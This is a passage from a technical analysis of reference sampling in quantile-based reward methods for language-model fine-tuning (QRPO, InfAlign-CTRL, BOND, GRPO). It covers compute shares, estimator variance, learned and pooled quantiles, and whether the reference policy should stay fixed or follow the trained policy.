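This count leaves out scoring and the completions that PPO generates. The policy and the reward model were both versions of PaLM 2 S, so a fuller count can treat their forward passes as equal. A reference sample takes two forward passes, one to write it and one to score it. A PPO completion takes the equivalent of six: one each for writing, scoring and finding its probability under the reference policy, and three for the update. The reference samples' share is then 200 / (200 + 480), or 29% again. If PPO also trains a value network of the same size, at three more forward passes per completion, the share falls to 22%.

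However, the amount of arithmetic is a poor predictor of running time. Generating a completion takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass over the finished text, but the model must produce the tokens (words or parts of words) one after another. Scoring and training process all tokens of a completion at once, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. During generation, the hardware must also repeatedly reload the model's weights from memory, and *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit on speed.

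*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) found that generation took 49% of an average training step with ordinary responses and 58% with long reasoning. Earlier studies that it cites reported shares of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured an average of 64% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

These shares give a better estimate of the time spent on reference samples. If generation takes a share s of the time needed to train on one completion, a reference sample takes about s as well. With K samples and E passes over the prompts, sampling takes

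K·s / (K·s + E)

of the total. The table applies this to K = 100 and E = 80.

| Measurement | Generation's share of a step | Implied share for reference samples |
|---|---|---|
| CantoneseLLM v2, first stage, 30B model | 23% | 22% |
| CantoneseLLM v2, first stage, 8B model | 37% | 32% |
| Gholipour and Assuncao, ordinary responses | 49% | 38% |
| Gholipour and Assuncao, long reasoning | 58% | 42% |
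| EfficientRollout, 7B model | 64% | 45% |
| CantoneseLLM v2, second stage, 8B model | 81% | 50% |
| CantoneseLLM v2, second stage, 30B model | 87% | 52% |

The dialogues and summaries in the InfAlign experiments were probably short, so the first few rows match them best, and 29% is a reasonable figure. That figure is too low for long reasoning, but the share could not exceed 100/180, or 56%, even if generation took all the time.

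The number of training passes matters more than the speed of generation. With ten passes instead of 80, the reference samples' share of the arithmetic in the original count rises from 29% to 77%. QRPO makes a single pass over two existing completions per prompt, which takes six forward passes. One reference sample accounts for 14% of the arithmetic, three for 33%, and 100 would account for 94%. The samples would take an even larger share of the time, because QRPO's training step involves no generation.

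### Sampling once or at every step

Training can reuse stored scores, so the number of samples needed per pass falls as the number of passes grows. InfAlign-CTRL draws 100 samples per prompt once, which averages 1.25 per prompt per pass over 80 passes. J-BOND draws two new reference samples per prompt at every step, which would total 160 per prompt over the same training. Drawing 100 samples once takes fewer samples than J-BOND's method if training makes more than 50 passes, and fewer than BOND's method, which draws 16 at each step, if it makes more than six.

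A developer can also reuse stored scores in other training runs, since the scores don't depend on β or the learning rate. Matrenok and colleagues tried nine combinations of these two settings for each model and data source. One set of scores can serve all nine runs if they start from the same reference policy.

Sampling in advance is also more efficient per completion. In ordinary online training, the policy update has to wait for the slowest completion in the batch. *EfficientRollout* recorded one step with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which half the completions finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took 123. A separate sampling job can start on the next prompt whenever a completion finishes, because the model doesn't change between completions. It also loads the model only once. In the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, restarting the generation software and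 sending it the updated weights took 15% of the time for the smaller model and 5% for the larger.

Drawing new samples at every step still has the advantage that their errors average out, and it is necessary when the reference policy keeps changing.

### The comparison with GRPO

GRPO compares each completion with the others in its group and trains on all of them, so it uses no separate reference samples. In the comparison by Balashankar and colleagues, GRPO scored 200 completions per prompt, a group of 100 in each of its two passes. InfAlign-CTRL scored 100 per prompt before training and another 80 during training, if each pass used one new completion per prompt.

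GRPO used more compute than InfAlign-CTRL for the same number of scored completions, because it trained on all 200 per prompt and InfAlign-CTRL trained on only 80. If writing a completion takes one forward pass and training on it takes the equivalent of three, GRPO used 800 forward passes per prompt and InfAlign-CTRL used 420. By this count, InfAlign-CTRL reached a similar standard win rate with about half the compute.

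However, the setup put GRPO at a disadvantage. It used groups of 100, while other work on GRPO often uses groups of four or eight. With groups of eight, the same 200 completions would have allowed 25 passes instead of two. Balashankar and colleagues also kept the policy that generated GRPO's completions fixed, which corresponds to one round of a method designed for several. InfAlign-CTRL's higher best-of-4 win rate is weak evidence of greater efficiency, because its reward was designed for best-of-4 and GRPO's was not. A fairer test would give both methods the same computing time and let each use its best group size or K.

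### Reference samples as training data

Reference samples take no extra compute if the developer needs them anyway. In QRPO, the same K completions can supply both the quantile scale and the training data, as in the LeetCode experiment by Matrenok and colleagues. Leaving each completion out of its own reference set avoids the self-inclusion bias without further sampling.

J-BOND reuses its two reference samples in another way: it also trains the policy to imitate the better one.

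Training on the reference samples saves compute only if they are good training data. In the QRPO sweep, this was true at β = 0.1 but less so at β = 0.003. If the dataset already contains good completions, as Magpie-Air does, every reference sample takes extra compute.

Training in several rounds makes reuse more useful. Matrenok and colleagues point to the Llama 3 models, whose developers ran several rounds of DPO at β = 0.1 and sampled new completions from the latest model each time. With QRPO, the completions from every round could go into a growing training set. Their scores would stay valid as long as the reward model stayed the same, but the older completions would need new ranks if the reference policy had changed.

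Stored completions are also useful for analysis. Matrenok and colleagues used theirs to find the normal range of answer lengths for each prompt, which let them check whether the trained models wrote unusually long answers.

### More prompts or more samples per prompt

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on new prompts or on more samples for each prompt. Suppose the quantity of interest is an average over n prompts, such as a training gradient. The noise in the quantile estimates contributes a variance of V/K per prompt, and everything else that differs between prompts contributes A. Each prompt also has a fixed cost, mainly for training on it, equal to the cost of c samples. A budget of B samples then pays for n = B/(K + c) prompts, and the variance of the average is

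(A + V/K) / n = (A + V/K)(K + c) / B.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on K: AK, which grows because more samples leave money for fewer prompts, and cV/K, which shrinks because the quantiles become more precise. The sum is smallest at

K = √(cV/A).

Suppose we draw one random reference completion per prompt and average their quantiles. The true quantiles are uniform, so A is 1/12 and V, the average of p(1 − p), is 1/6. The best K is therefore √(2c). The table gives this K for three values of c, along with the variance at other values of K as a multiple of the minimum.

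| Fixed cost per prompt (c) | Best K | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 1.4 | 1.03 | 2.3 | 18 |
| 160 samples | 18 | 2.4 | 1.03 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 samples | 45 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.03 |

The first row resembles a single pass over one existing completion per prompt, if generating a sample takes as long as training on one. The second resembles 80 passes of online training in which generation takes half the time. This simple model supports QRPO's choice of one sample and, less exactly, InfAlign-CTRL's choice of 100. At 80 passes, using 100 samples instead of 18 raises the variance by a third, but in a single pass, using 100 would make the variance 18 times the minimum. The last row might apply if people had to write each prompt and a good answer to it.

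Real gradients vary between prompts for many reasons besides the quantile, and this variation raises A and lowers the best K. Repeated passes raise the best K, because they average out the noise from newly generated completions but not the errors in stored scores. Because the best K scales with the square root of V/A, a fourfold error in estimating V/A changes the best K only by a factor of two.

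The formula doesn't apply when new prompts are unavailable. Once a developer has used all the LeetCode problems, for example, any remaining budget can only go into more samples, more training or a larger model. The formula also fails for a transformed quantile, because more prompts don't remove the bias. A bias of b/K adds b²/K² to the squared error. For large K, the best value is then about (2b²B/A)^(1/3), so a developer with eight times the budget should double K.

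Few experiments test this split. Matrenok and colleagues kept the prompts fixed as they increased K, so larger values also required more samples in total. In GRPO research, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) varies both the number of prompts per step and the number of completions per prompt, with settings such as 8 × 8 and 32 × 4. It reports finding no earlier comparison of prompt-selection methods that did so.

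### Different sample sizes for different prompts

Many recent GRPO methods give some prompts more completions than others. With a pass/fail reward and a success probability s, all G completions in a group get the same score with probability

s^G + (1 − s)^G,

and the group then teaches the policy nothing. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates the remedy with two questions that would normally get eight completions each. It suggests four for the easier question and 12 for the harder one.

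The gain from this change may be small. If the success probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1, the expected number of useful groups rises only from 1.56 to 1.59, because the easier question now sometimes produces four identical results. A method that reduces the variance of the gradient may gain more than this count suggests.

*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts each prompt's success probability with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that infers values from similar cases. It then assigns completions one at a time, each to the prompt where it would most reduce the gradient's variance. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty and shifts completions towards groups where they are more useful, keeping the average number per prompt fixed. *Dataset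 Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) assumes, like the formula above, that each prompt's variance is inversely proportional to its number of completions. It gives fewer completions to prompts that keep producing identical scores.

Varying the number of samples K across completions helps much less when estimating quantiles of a continuous reward. These quantiles have the same distribution under the reference policy for every prompt, so for a given K, the noise in an estimate depends only on the training completion's true quantile p. The best allocation makes K proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which gives median completions the most samples. Even if the developer knew every p in advance, this would reduce the total variance for random reference completions by only about 7%.

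Using the scores to decide when to stop sampling would also bias the estimate. Suppose a program draws one reference sample, then draws a second only if the completion doesn't beat the first. For a completion with a true quantile of 0.8, the estimate is 1 with probability 0.8, 0.5 with probability 0.16 and 0 with probability 0.04, so it averages 0.88. A developer can avoid this bias by fixing K before drawing the samples, for instance from a prediction.

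For pass/fail rewards, a predicted success probability could replace the reference samples, because it determines the whole reward distribution, including the quantiles of right and wrong answers. But the prediction would have to be for the reference policy, and GRPO methods predict the success of the policy being trained.

### A learned quantile model

Counting treats each prompt separately, even when two prompts have almost the same reward distribution. Sessa and colleagues therefore tested a neural network that predicts the quantile from the prompt and the completion. They started from a copy of the reference policy and trained it as a classifier. For each completion, the program draws one reference sample and records whether it scores no higher. If the network predicts q, its expected loss is

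−[ p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q) ],

which is lowest at q = p. The network never sees a true quantile, only single comparisons, but it can combine those from many similar prompts.

In this test, on XSum summaries with N = 8, the network did about as well as 16 counted samples, so it could save a lot of time. If generating a sample takes as long as three forward passes, 16 samples take as long as 48 passes, while one sample and a network update take as long as six. However, the developer must also keep a second trainable network in memory. Sessa and colleagues report no timings, and they tested only one small model on one task.

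The predictions also lack two guarantees that counting provides. They can be wrong in the same direction for a whole class of prompts, and more training prompts won't necessarily correct that. The network can also give the higher-scoring of two completions the lower quantile. Sessa and colleagues suggest building the correct order into the network. However, a standard classifier's output lies strictly between 0 and 1, so its logarithm is always finite.

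A developer could combine a prediction q with a few counted samples. If n of K samples score no higher, the combined estimate is

(n + a·q) / (K + a),

where a is the number of samples that the prediction is worth. With eight out of ten, q = 0.9 and a = 10, the result is 0.85. This halves the sampling noise, but it also passes on half of any error in the prediction. Add-one smoothing is the special case in which q is always 0.5 and a is 2.

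### Fitted curves and stored quantiles

Sessa and colleagues also suggest assuming a shape for the reward distribution, such as a normal curve. The developer calculates the mean and standard deviation of a few reference scores and reads the quantile off the fitted curve. The ten scores in the running example have a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.94. A score of 1.0 is 0.71 standard deviations above the mean, so its estimated quantile is 0.76. Counting gave 0.8. The QRPO threshold at β = 0.1 is 0.77, which lies between the two estimates, so they lead to opposite first updates.

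If the rewards are normally distributed, the fitted curve's variance in large samples is about 64% of the counting variance at the median, 62% at p = 0.9 and 27% at p = 0.99. The curve helps most near the top because it uses scores from the whole distribution to locate the tail, where a small sample may contain no scores. It also keeps the order of completions.

If the rewards are not normally distributed, the normal curve is wrong however many samples the developer draws. Matrenok and colleagues observed that their rewards had a right tail. As an extreme case, suppose the rewards follow an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail. A normal curve with the correct mean and standard deviation then puts the median completion at 0.38 instead of 0.5. At the median, counting is more accurate with 18 or more samples. At p = 0.99, the curve gives 0.9998, which makes the completion look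 about 60 times rarer than it is. At β = 0.1, using the curve would lower the probability of completions with true quantiles from 0.77 to 0.82 when it should rise.

Another option is to store only a few values per prompt, such as the median. Balashankar and colleagues mention using per-prompt median rewards for calibration in their safety experiments, though their general method uses all 100 scores. In another experiment, the model generated answers to each prompt until one scored above the 85th percentile of that prompt's reference rewards, or until it had generated 32.

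Storing fewer values saves almost nothing, because the scores take up little space and the developer still has to generate the samples behind them. It also loses information. Subtracting the median gives every prompt's rewards the same centre but leaves their spreads different. Unless the rewards are also transformed, it doesn't change the optimal policy, because it shifts every reward for a prompt by the same constant. A few quantiles are more useful as the output of a network that predicts them from the prompt. The program would run this network once per prompt and interpolate between the predicted quantiles. Completions would keep their reward order as long as those quantiles were in increasing order.

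### Pooling rewards across prompts

Completions that training has already produced can serve as reference samples without any extra generation. Ousherovitch and Tewari kept the latest 4,000 rewards in a buffer when they trained their protein-generating model. For each new protein, they counted how many of these rewards were strictly lower than its own, applied add-one smoothing and clipped the result to between 0.001 and 0.999.

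With 4,000 independent rewards, the standard deviation of the estimate is at most 0.008. Smoothing changes a full buffer's estimate by less than 0.0003. The limits also have little effect, because they change only the top and bottom 0.1% or so. For N = 8, they lower the largest best-of-N weight from 8 to 7.94. Both adjustments matter more when the buffer is small or when a logarithm is taken.

Pooling works here because the task has no prompts, so all the rewards are on the same scale. The main remaining error is that the rewards in the buffer are out of date. They come from recent versions of the policy instead of a fixed reference, so if the policy is improving quickly, new proteins look better against them than they would against current rewards.

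A single buffer shared across prompts mixes different reward distributions. Suppose rewards are normal with standard deviation 1, but with mean 0 on one prompt and 2 on another. A score of 1 has a true quantile of 0.84 on the first prompt and 0.16 on the second, but the pooled estimate is 0.5 for both. QRPO at β = 0.1 would discourage a good answer to the first prompt, and more samples would not correct this because the pooled estimate would still converge to 0.5.

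The InfAlign plot of 100 responses to each of ten prompts suggests that such errors would be common. The curve relating scores to ranks differed from prompt to prompt, and a pooled buffer would replace all the curves with one. Ten prompts and one reward model are too few to show how large the typical error would be.

A compromise is to subtract each prompt's mean, divide by its standard deviation and pool only the standardised scores. This needs a few samples per prompt and assumes every prompt's distribution has the same shape, though not that it is normal. A developer can test this or any other shortcut on a few hundred prompts with 100 reference samples each. For fresh reference completions of a prompt, the estimated quantiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 1. The developer has to check this for each prompt separately, because pooled estimates can be uniform even when they are too high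 on half the prompts and too low on the rest.

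## Whether the reference should stay fixed or follow the improving policy

The reference policy sets the quantile scale and anchors the KL penalty. QRPO and InfAlign-CTRL keep it fixed for both purposes, while J-BOND updates it for both. A developer could also update it for only one.

### How a fixed scale saturates

With a fixed reference, the developer draws the samples once, and a quantile of 0.9 means the same thing throughout training. But as the policy improves, more of its completions outscore every stored sample and receive the maximum estimate, p̂ = 1.0.

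Suppose the policy has become as good as best-of-N sampling from the reference policy. The reward of one of its completions is then distributed like the highest of N reference draws. Together with the K stored samples, that makes N + K independent draws from one distribution. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so the completion beats all K samples with probability

N / (N + K).

With ten samples, this is 44% for N = 8 and 91% for N = 100. With 100 samples, it is 7% and 50%.

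QRPO's optimal policy has the density exp(p/β)/Z on the quantile scale, and a completion at p beats all K samples with probability p^K. The overall probability is therefore

(1/Z) · ∫₀¹ p^K · exp(p/β) dp,

which is close to 1/(1 + Kβ). For β = 0.1 and ten samples, the exact value is 0.49. So about half of this policy's completions would receive the top estimate. In about a third of pairs both completions would, and the reward couldn't rank them. At β = 0.01, 91% of completions would receive the top estimate.

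Drawing more reference samples restores the ranking, but the true quantile also saturates, and more samples don't help with that. A best-of-N policy has an average quantile of N/(N + 1), so going from best-of-32 to best-of-64 raises the average only from 0.970 to 0.985. If rewards are normally distributed, the same step still raises the average reward by 0.27 standard deviations, about half as much as going from one sample to best-of-2. At β = 0.1, the step from best-of-32 to best-of-64 would add 0.015 to the quantile reward and 0.068 to the KL penalty, so the objective peaks well before it.

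Matrenok and colleagues write that QRPO's quantiles become less informative once the model has improved far beyond the reference policy, and they suggest training in several rounds with an updated reference.

How much this choice matters depends on the method. In offline QRPO, the scored completions come from a fixed dataset, so their quantiles don't rise during training. J-BOND could hardly work with a fixed reference, because its reward penalises a completion only if both reference samples outscore it. At the start of training, this happens to one completion in three. With a best-of-16 policy scored against the original model, it would happen to one in 153.

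### Periodic updates in iterative BOND

Iterative BOND trains the policy to imitate best-of-n sampling from an anchor policy, using a small n. After a set number of steps, the current policy becomes the new anchor, and training continues.

If the reference follows the policy, the improvements multiply across rounds. Given N groups of N reference completions, best-of-N sampling picks the best of each group, and a second application picks the best of those N winners, which is the best of all N² completions. The same result follows from quantiles. A best-of-N policy produces a completion at or below reference quantile p with probability p^N, so a completion at quantile p under the reference is at p^N under the new policy and at p^(N²) after another round. If every round reaches its target exactly, M rounds are equivalent to best-of-N^M sampling from the original model. Ten rounds that each target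 best-of-2 therefore give best-of-1,024.

Sessa and colleagues compared the two approaches using their T5 model on XSum. In the iterative runs, they updated the anchor every 1,000 steps, with n = 2 and n = 4. In the fixed runs, they trained ordinary BOND with a fixed reference and N = 4, 8 and 16. The average reward and average log-quantile levelled off in all three fixed runs, earliest for N = 4, but kept rising in both iterative runs, faster with n = 4. At equal KL divergence from the original model, the two approaches achieved about the same log-quantile.

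The fixed runs would have levelled off even with perfect quantile estimates. Under a best-of-N policy the average of log p is −1/N, so the targets for these runs were −0.25, −0.125 and −0.063. A fixed run with N = 256 would have been a harder test of the iterative method, but difficult to carry out. BOND's imitation term needs real best-of-N samples, and at N = 256 about 94% of the target policy's completions would beat all 16 of the samples used to estimate quantiles. The experiment therefore shows that small steps can take the policy a long way without extra KL, but not that a fixed reference leads to worse policies at the same distance.

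### A moving-average anchor

J-BOND updates its anchor after every step, by a small amount:

θ_anchor ← (1 − η) · θ_anchor + η · θ,

where θ stands for the weights of the trained policy. This is an exponential moving average (EMA). It averages the weights of past policies, not their output probabilities, and gives recent weights more influence.

In a test on Gemma 7B, Sessa and colleagues compared an EMA anchor with η = 0.02 to an anchor replaced with the current policy every 50 steps. The reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the run with the EMA anchor stayed considerably closer to the original model. They attribute the benefit to weight averaging, which reduces variance. The two anchors may also differ in how far they trail the policy, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. If the weights moved at a constant speed, the EMA anchor would trail by about 49 steps and the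 other by 0 to 50 steps, or 25 on average.

Sessa and colleagues tried η values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on Gemma 2B, and the reward rose faster when the anchor moved faster. They also added an extra KL penalty with weights from 0 to 2. A larger weight slowed the policy's movement away from the original model and could improve the reward at a given KL divergence. Because this penalty pulls the policy towards the moving anchor, it limits the speed of drift but not the final distance. They warn that moving the anchor too slowly limits optimisation, while moving it too fast makes training less stable.

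Other reinforcement learning methods for language models have since used moving-average anchors. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses one, and notes that deep Q-learning, an older method for tasks such as video games, has long used the same kind of average.

### Several rounds of QRPO

Matrenok and colleagues argue that training for N rounds at β, using the latest policy as the reference each time, leads to the same optimal policy as one round at β/N. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so N rounds multiply them by exp(N·r/β). This lets a developer keep a strong penalty in every round and still move far from the original model.

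The argument is correct if the reward r stays the same. But a quantile depends on the reference policy, so recomputing it against a new reference changes the reward.

To see the difference, let t be a completion's quantile under the original reference policy. After one round, the optimal policy's density on this scale is exp(t/β)/Z. A completion at t then has a new quantile, equal to the share of the first-round policy's completions that score no higher:

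G(t) = (exp(t/β) − 1) / (exp(1/β) − 1).

If the developer recomputes the quantiles, the second-round density is

exp(t/β) · exp(G(t)/β) / Z².

If the developer keeps the original quantiles, it is proportional to exp(2t/β), the same as after one round at β/2. The table compares these policies, assuming continuous rewards and perfect training.

| Training | Average original quantile | KL from the original model | Multiplier at t = 1 |
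|---|---|---|---|
| One round at β = 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.3 | 10 |
| Two rounds at β = 0.1, original quantiles | 0.95 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Two rounds at β = 0.1, recomputed quantiles | 0.989 | 3.5 | 100 |
| One round at β = 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.6 | 100 |

With recomputed quantiles, two rounds at β = 0.1 come close to one round at β = 0.01. For small β, M rounds act roughly like one round at β^M, compared with β/M if the original quantiles are kept. Recomputing spreads the current policy's rewards over the full quantile scale again, so the second round moves the policy as far from its new reference as the first moved it from the original, a KL divergence of 1.3. With the original quantiles, the second round moves it only 0.19 and the third 0.07, because most of its responses already score near the top of the scale.

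With the reward log p and β = 1/(N − 1), one round gives the best-of-N policy. A second round that uses the original quantiles multiplies the probabilities by another factor proportional to p^(N−1), which gives best-of-(2N − 1). If the second round uses recomputed quantiles instead, it gives best-of-N². For N = 8, the two results are best-of-15 and best-of-64.

Matrenok and colleagues are still right about the broader point that several cautious rounds can replace one aggressive round. But a developer who relies on β/N will move the model much further than planned.

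A developer can keep the original quantiles, but then QRPO's constant has to change. In the second round at β = 0.1, the correct threshold is 0.93 instead of 0.77. If the developer updates the reference policy in the loss but not the stored scores or the constant, the first update will raise the probability of 90% of the new reference policy's completions. The corrected threshold also assumes that the first round reached its optimum, which real training seldom does. Recomputed quantiles are uniform under the new reference policy however the earlier round turned out, so the usual constant is right in every round.

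### The current policy as the reference

A developer can also use the policy being trained as the reference, ranking each completion against others from that same policy. This needs no separate reference samples. If the program draws eight completions for a prompt and compares each with the other seven, the completions receive scores of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1.

If the reference follows the policy, the average quantile is always one half, since two completions from the same policy are equally likely to win. This is true however good the policy is, so the score no longer shows absolute progress. GRPO's group-normalised rewards always average zero for a similar reason, though unlike ranks they keep the relative distances between scores. In both cases the developer has to track progress another way, such as with the raw reward.

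Ousherovitch and Tewari consider the current policy the right reference because, in best-of-N sampling, a completion has to beat others from the model that users will actually run. With exact quantiles, their weight N·p^(N−1) averages 1 however good the policy is. Their second protein task was to generate a protein with a property complementary to that of a given one. Models trained for best-of-N averaged 5.4 to 5.8 on a single attempt, compared with 7.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning, but their best scores from 32 attempts averaged more than 9.9, compared with 8.9. The lower single-attempt scores are acceptable for best-of-N sampling, but ranks within a batch would not have revealed them.

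Without some tie to a fixed policy, the process has no natural stopping point short of the highest-scoring answers. Any policy whose completions vary in reward has some that are better than its own median, and training shifts probability towards them. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, analyse where this leads. They prove that iterative best-of-N sampling converges to an equilibrium of a game in which two copies of the policy compete for the higher reward. They then propose a simpler version of the game, based on win rates, that keeps a KL penalty towards the original model. In its solution, no other policy can do better against the solution itself once the penalty is taken into account:

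π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(q(y)/β),

where q(y) is the mid-rank quantile of y under π*. The quantile scale moves with the policy, but the KL penalty stays anchored to the original model.

With continuous rewards, this equation has an exact solution, which can be compared with QRPO's optimal policy to see the effect of the moving scale. At β = 0.1, both policies win 90% of comparisons with the original model, but the KL divergence is 2.7 for the exact solution and 1.3 for QRPO. Half of the exact solution's completions fall in the top 0.7% of the original scale, but 7% fall below the original median, compared with 0.7% for QRPO. This happens because answers below the original median all have quantiles between 0 and 0.07 on the moving scale, so training does little to distinguish between them and mostly separates very good answers from each other. The fixed quantile scale is therefore the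 better choice for a developer who wants to beat the original model at the lowest KL.

The algorithm needs only two completions per prompt, one to score and one for comparison. With a squared loss, as in QRPO, one comparison is enough on average. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations and compared it with a variant of J-BOND and with SPPO, a self-play method that has no KL penalty towards the original model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, their model's score rose from 7.99 after the first iteration to 8.20 after the third, while the J-BOND variant fell from 7.86 to 7.78 and SPPO from 8.03 to 7.91. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their model rose from 75.8% to 77.2%, while the J-BOND variant stayed at 76.1%. SPPO did best on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and improved with each iteration. The differences are small and reported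 without error bars, so they are only weak evidence for keeping the model close to the original.

### Experiments with fixed and updated references

Several studies from 2026 directly compare fixed and updated references. They use raw rewards, so the reference is used only to compute the KL penalty or to generate training samples, not to set a quantile scale.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts, with a reference that was either fixed or reset to the current policy at regular intervals. A separate, larger reward model judged the results. They also trained assistants on the AlpacaFarm dataset, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests GRPO, AGRO and its own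 method, GGPO, on tasks with checkable answers, with updates every 160 steps.

| Method and task | Model | Fixed reference | Updated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, summaries (win rate) | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| GRPO, summaries (win rate) | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| GRPO, summaries (win rate) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| GRPO, summaries (win rate) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
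| GRPO, AlpacaFarm (win rate) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| GRPO, AlpacaFarm (win rate) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| GRPO, AlpacaFarm (win rate) | Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |
| GRPO, checkable answers (accuracy) | Qwen3 1.7B | 42.6% | 42.4% |
| AGRO, checkable answers (accuracy) | Qwen3 1.7B | 41.5% | 45.1% |
| GGPO, checkable answers (accuracy) | Qwen3 1.7B | 33.0% | 46.6% |

Updating the reference helped greatly in some cases and not at all in others. GRPO gained 8 to 16 points on three of the four summary models but nothing on tasks with checkable answers. DPO also gained little or nothing on the summary task. GGPO depended heavily on updates, though its fixed-reference result comes from a single run. It scored 45.0% with updates every 320 steps instead of every 160, so the exact interval mattered much less than updating at all.

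Ackermann and colleagues also derive that, with an unchanged reward, i rounds at β should have the same optimum as one round at β/i. Yet when they trained Pythia 1B with a fixed reference at a range of β values, none of the resulting models matched the one trained with resets. So even where the algebra is exact, the path training takes can matter more than the optimum. They suggest that long training between resets leads the policy to regions where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward, and where the reward model is more accurate. They also note that resets require many more gradient steps.

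*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. With a fixed reference, the policy can get close to the highest reward only if the KL penalty is weak. Training can then shift probability to fairly good answers so quickly that the best answers almost disappear from the policy's samples, even while the average reward rises. Progress stalls because the policy can't learn from answers it doesn't produce. The paper proves this for a constructed example in which the original model finds a best answer within six attempts on average. The number of steps a standard policy-gradient method needs to get within ε of the best possible reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε. With a strong penalty and regular resets of the reference, it grows only about as fast as 1/ε³.

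The example is a worst case, so it doesn't show how often real training stalls this way. The theory also assumes that the reward stays the same after a reset. Recomputing the quantiles changes the reward, which violates that assumption, but every round still keeps the policy close to its current reference, which is the feature that makes resets work.

*ARMOR* (2026) comes closer to the quantile setting, because its method trains partly on samples from an anchor policy. Resetting the anchor after 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher peak performance than never resetting it. Starting with a checkpoint at its peak as the anchor gave a much better final model than starting with one whose performance had already dropped, although the method improved both.

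None of these experiments updates the quantile reference while keeping the KL reference fixed, or vice versa. The BOND runs updated both together. Comparing all four combinations, with the same number of reference samples in each, would show which update brings the benefit.

### Resampling and stale scores

Updating the reference requires no extra samples if the method already draws new ones at every step, but a method that stores scores has to draw a new set after each update. For InfAlign-CTRL, three updates would require four sets of 100 samples instead of one, raising sampling's share of the training compute from 29% to 63%. Four sets of 25 would keep that share at 29% but double the standard deviation of each estimate. The smaller sets would also distort InfAlign-CTRL's exponential, so that t = 10 would act more like t = 8 near the top of the scale.

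Reusing each round's fresh training completions as reference samples avoids most of this computation, but QRPO still needs one forward pass per training completion to compute its probability under the new reference policy.

After an exact best-of-2 round, the old scores would in theory be enough without resampling, because a completion's new quantile is the square of its old one. But real policies miss their targets by unknown amounts, and few of the old scores fall in the range where the new policy's completions lie. Using the old quantiles uncorrected is worse. A completion at 0.8 on the old scale would be at 0.64 on the new one, which is below QRPO's threshold at β = 0.1 instead of above it. Mixing old and new scores doesn't solve this either, because the quantiles would then refer to a blend of two policies and would not be uniform under either.

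The stored scores can indicate when to update the reference. If the current policy's completions have an average estimated quantile of A, the policy is roughly as good as best-of-m sampling from the reference, with m = A/(1 − A). An average of 0.8 gives m = 4, and an average of 0.95 gives m = 19. With ten stored samples, 29% of completions beat all of them in the first case and 66% in the second. With 100 samples, the shares would be 4% and 16%, so a larger reference set allows less frequent updates.

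### Drift from the original model

After the first few rounds, each exact best-of-2 round adds about log 2, or 0.69, to the KL divergence from the original model. The divergence therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds, and Sessa and colleagues observed a linear increase with J-BOND. They see an advantage in not having to choose a penalty strength in advance. But the developer must instead decide when to stop, since nothing in the method keeps the policy near the original model. Training for more rounds also gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model.

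There is some evidence that samples from a fixed reference help preserve general skills. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) reports tests of common sense after training on school maths. BOLT, which trains on completions from the reference policy, lost 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points on three tests. GRPO lost 0.5 to 0.9 points, and fine-tuning on worked solutions lost 0.9 to 2.1. On a fourth test, of reading comprehension, all methods improved, and fine-tuning on solutions gained the most. The differences are small and come from single runs, and the study did not include an updated reference.

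Updating the reference can also hide a decline. If the policy gets worse and then becomes the reference, its poor answers look average again. If the reference is always the current policy, the average quantile stays at one half even as the policy declines. A developer can guard against this by keeping the original model's scores for a few hundred prompts and checking each new policy against them. Quantiles computed from those scores will eventually saturate, but they still show when a policy is getting worse. The raw rewards on the same prompts show whether it is still improving.
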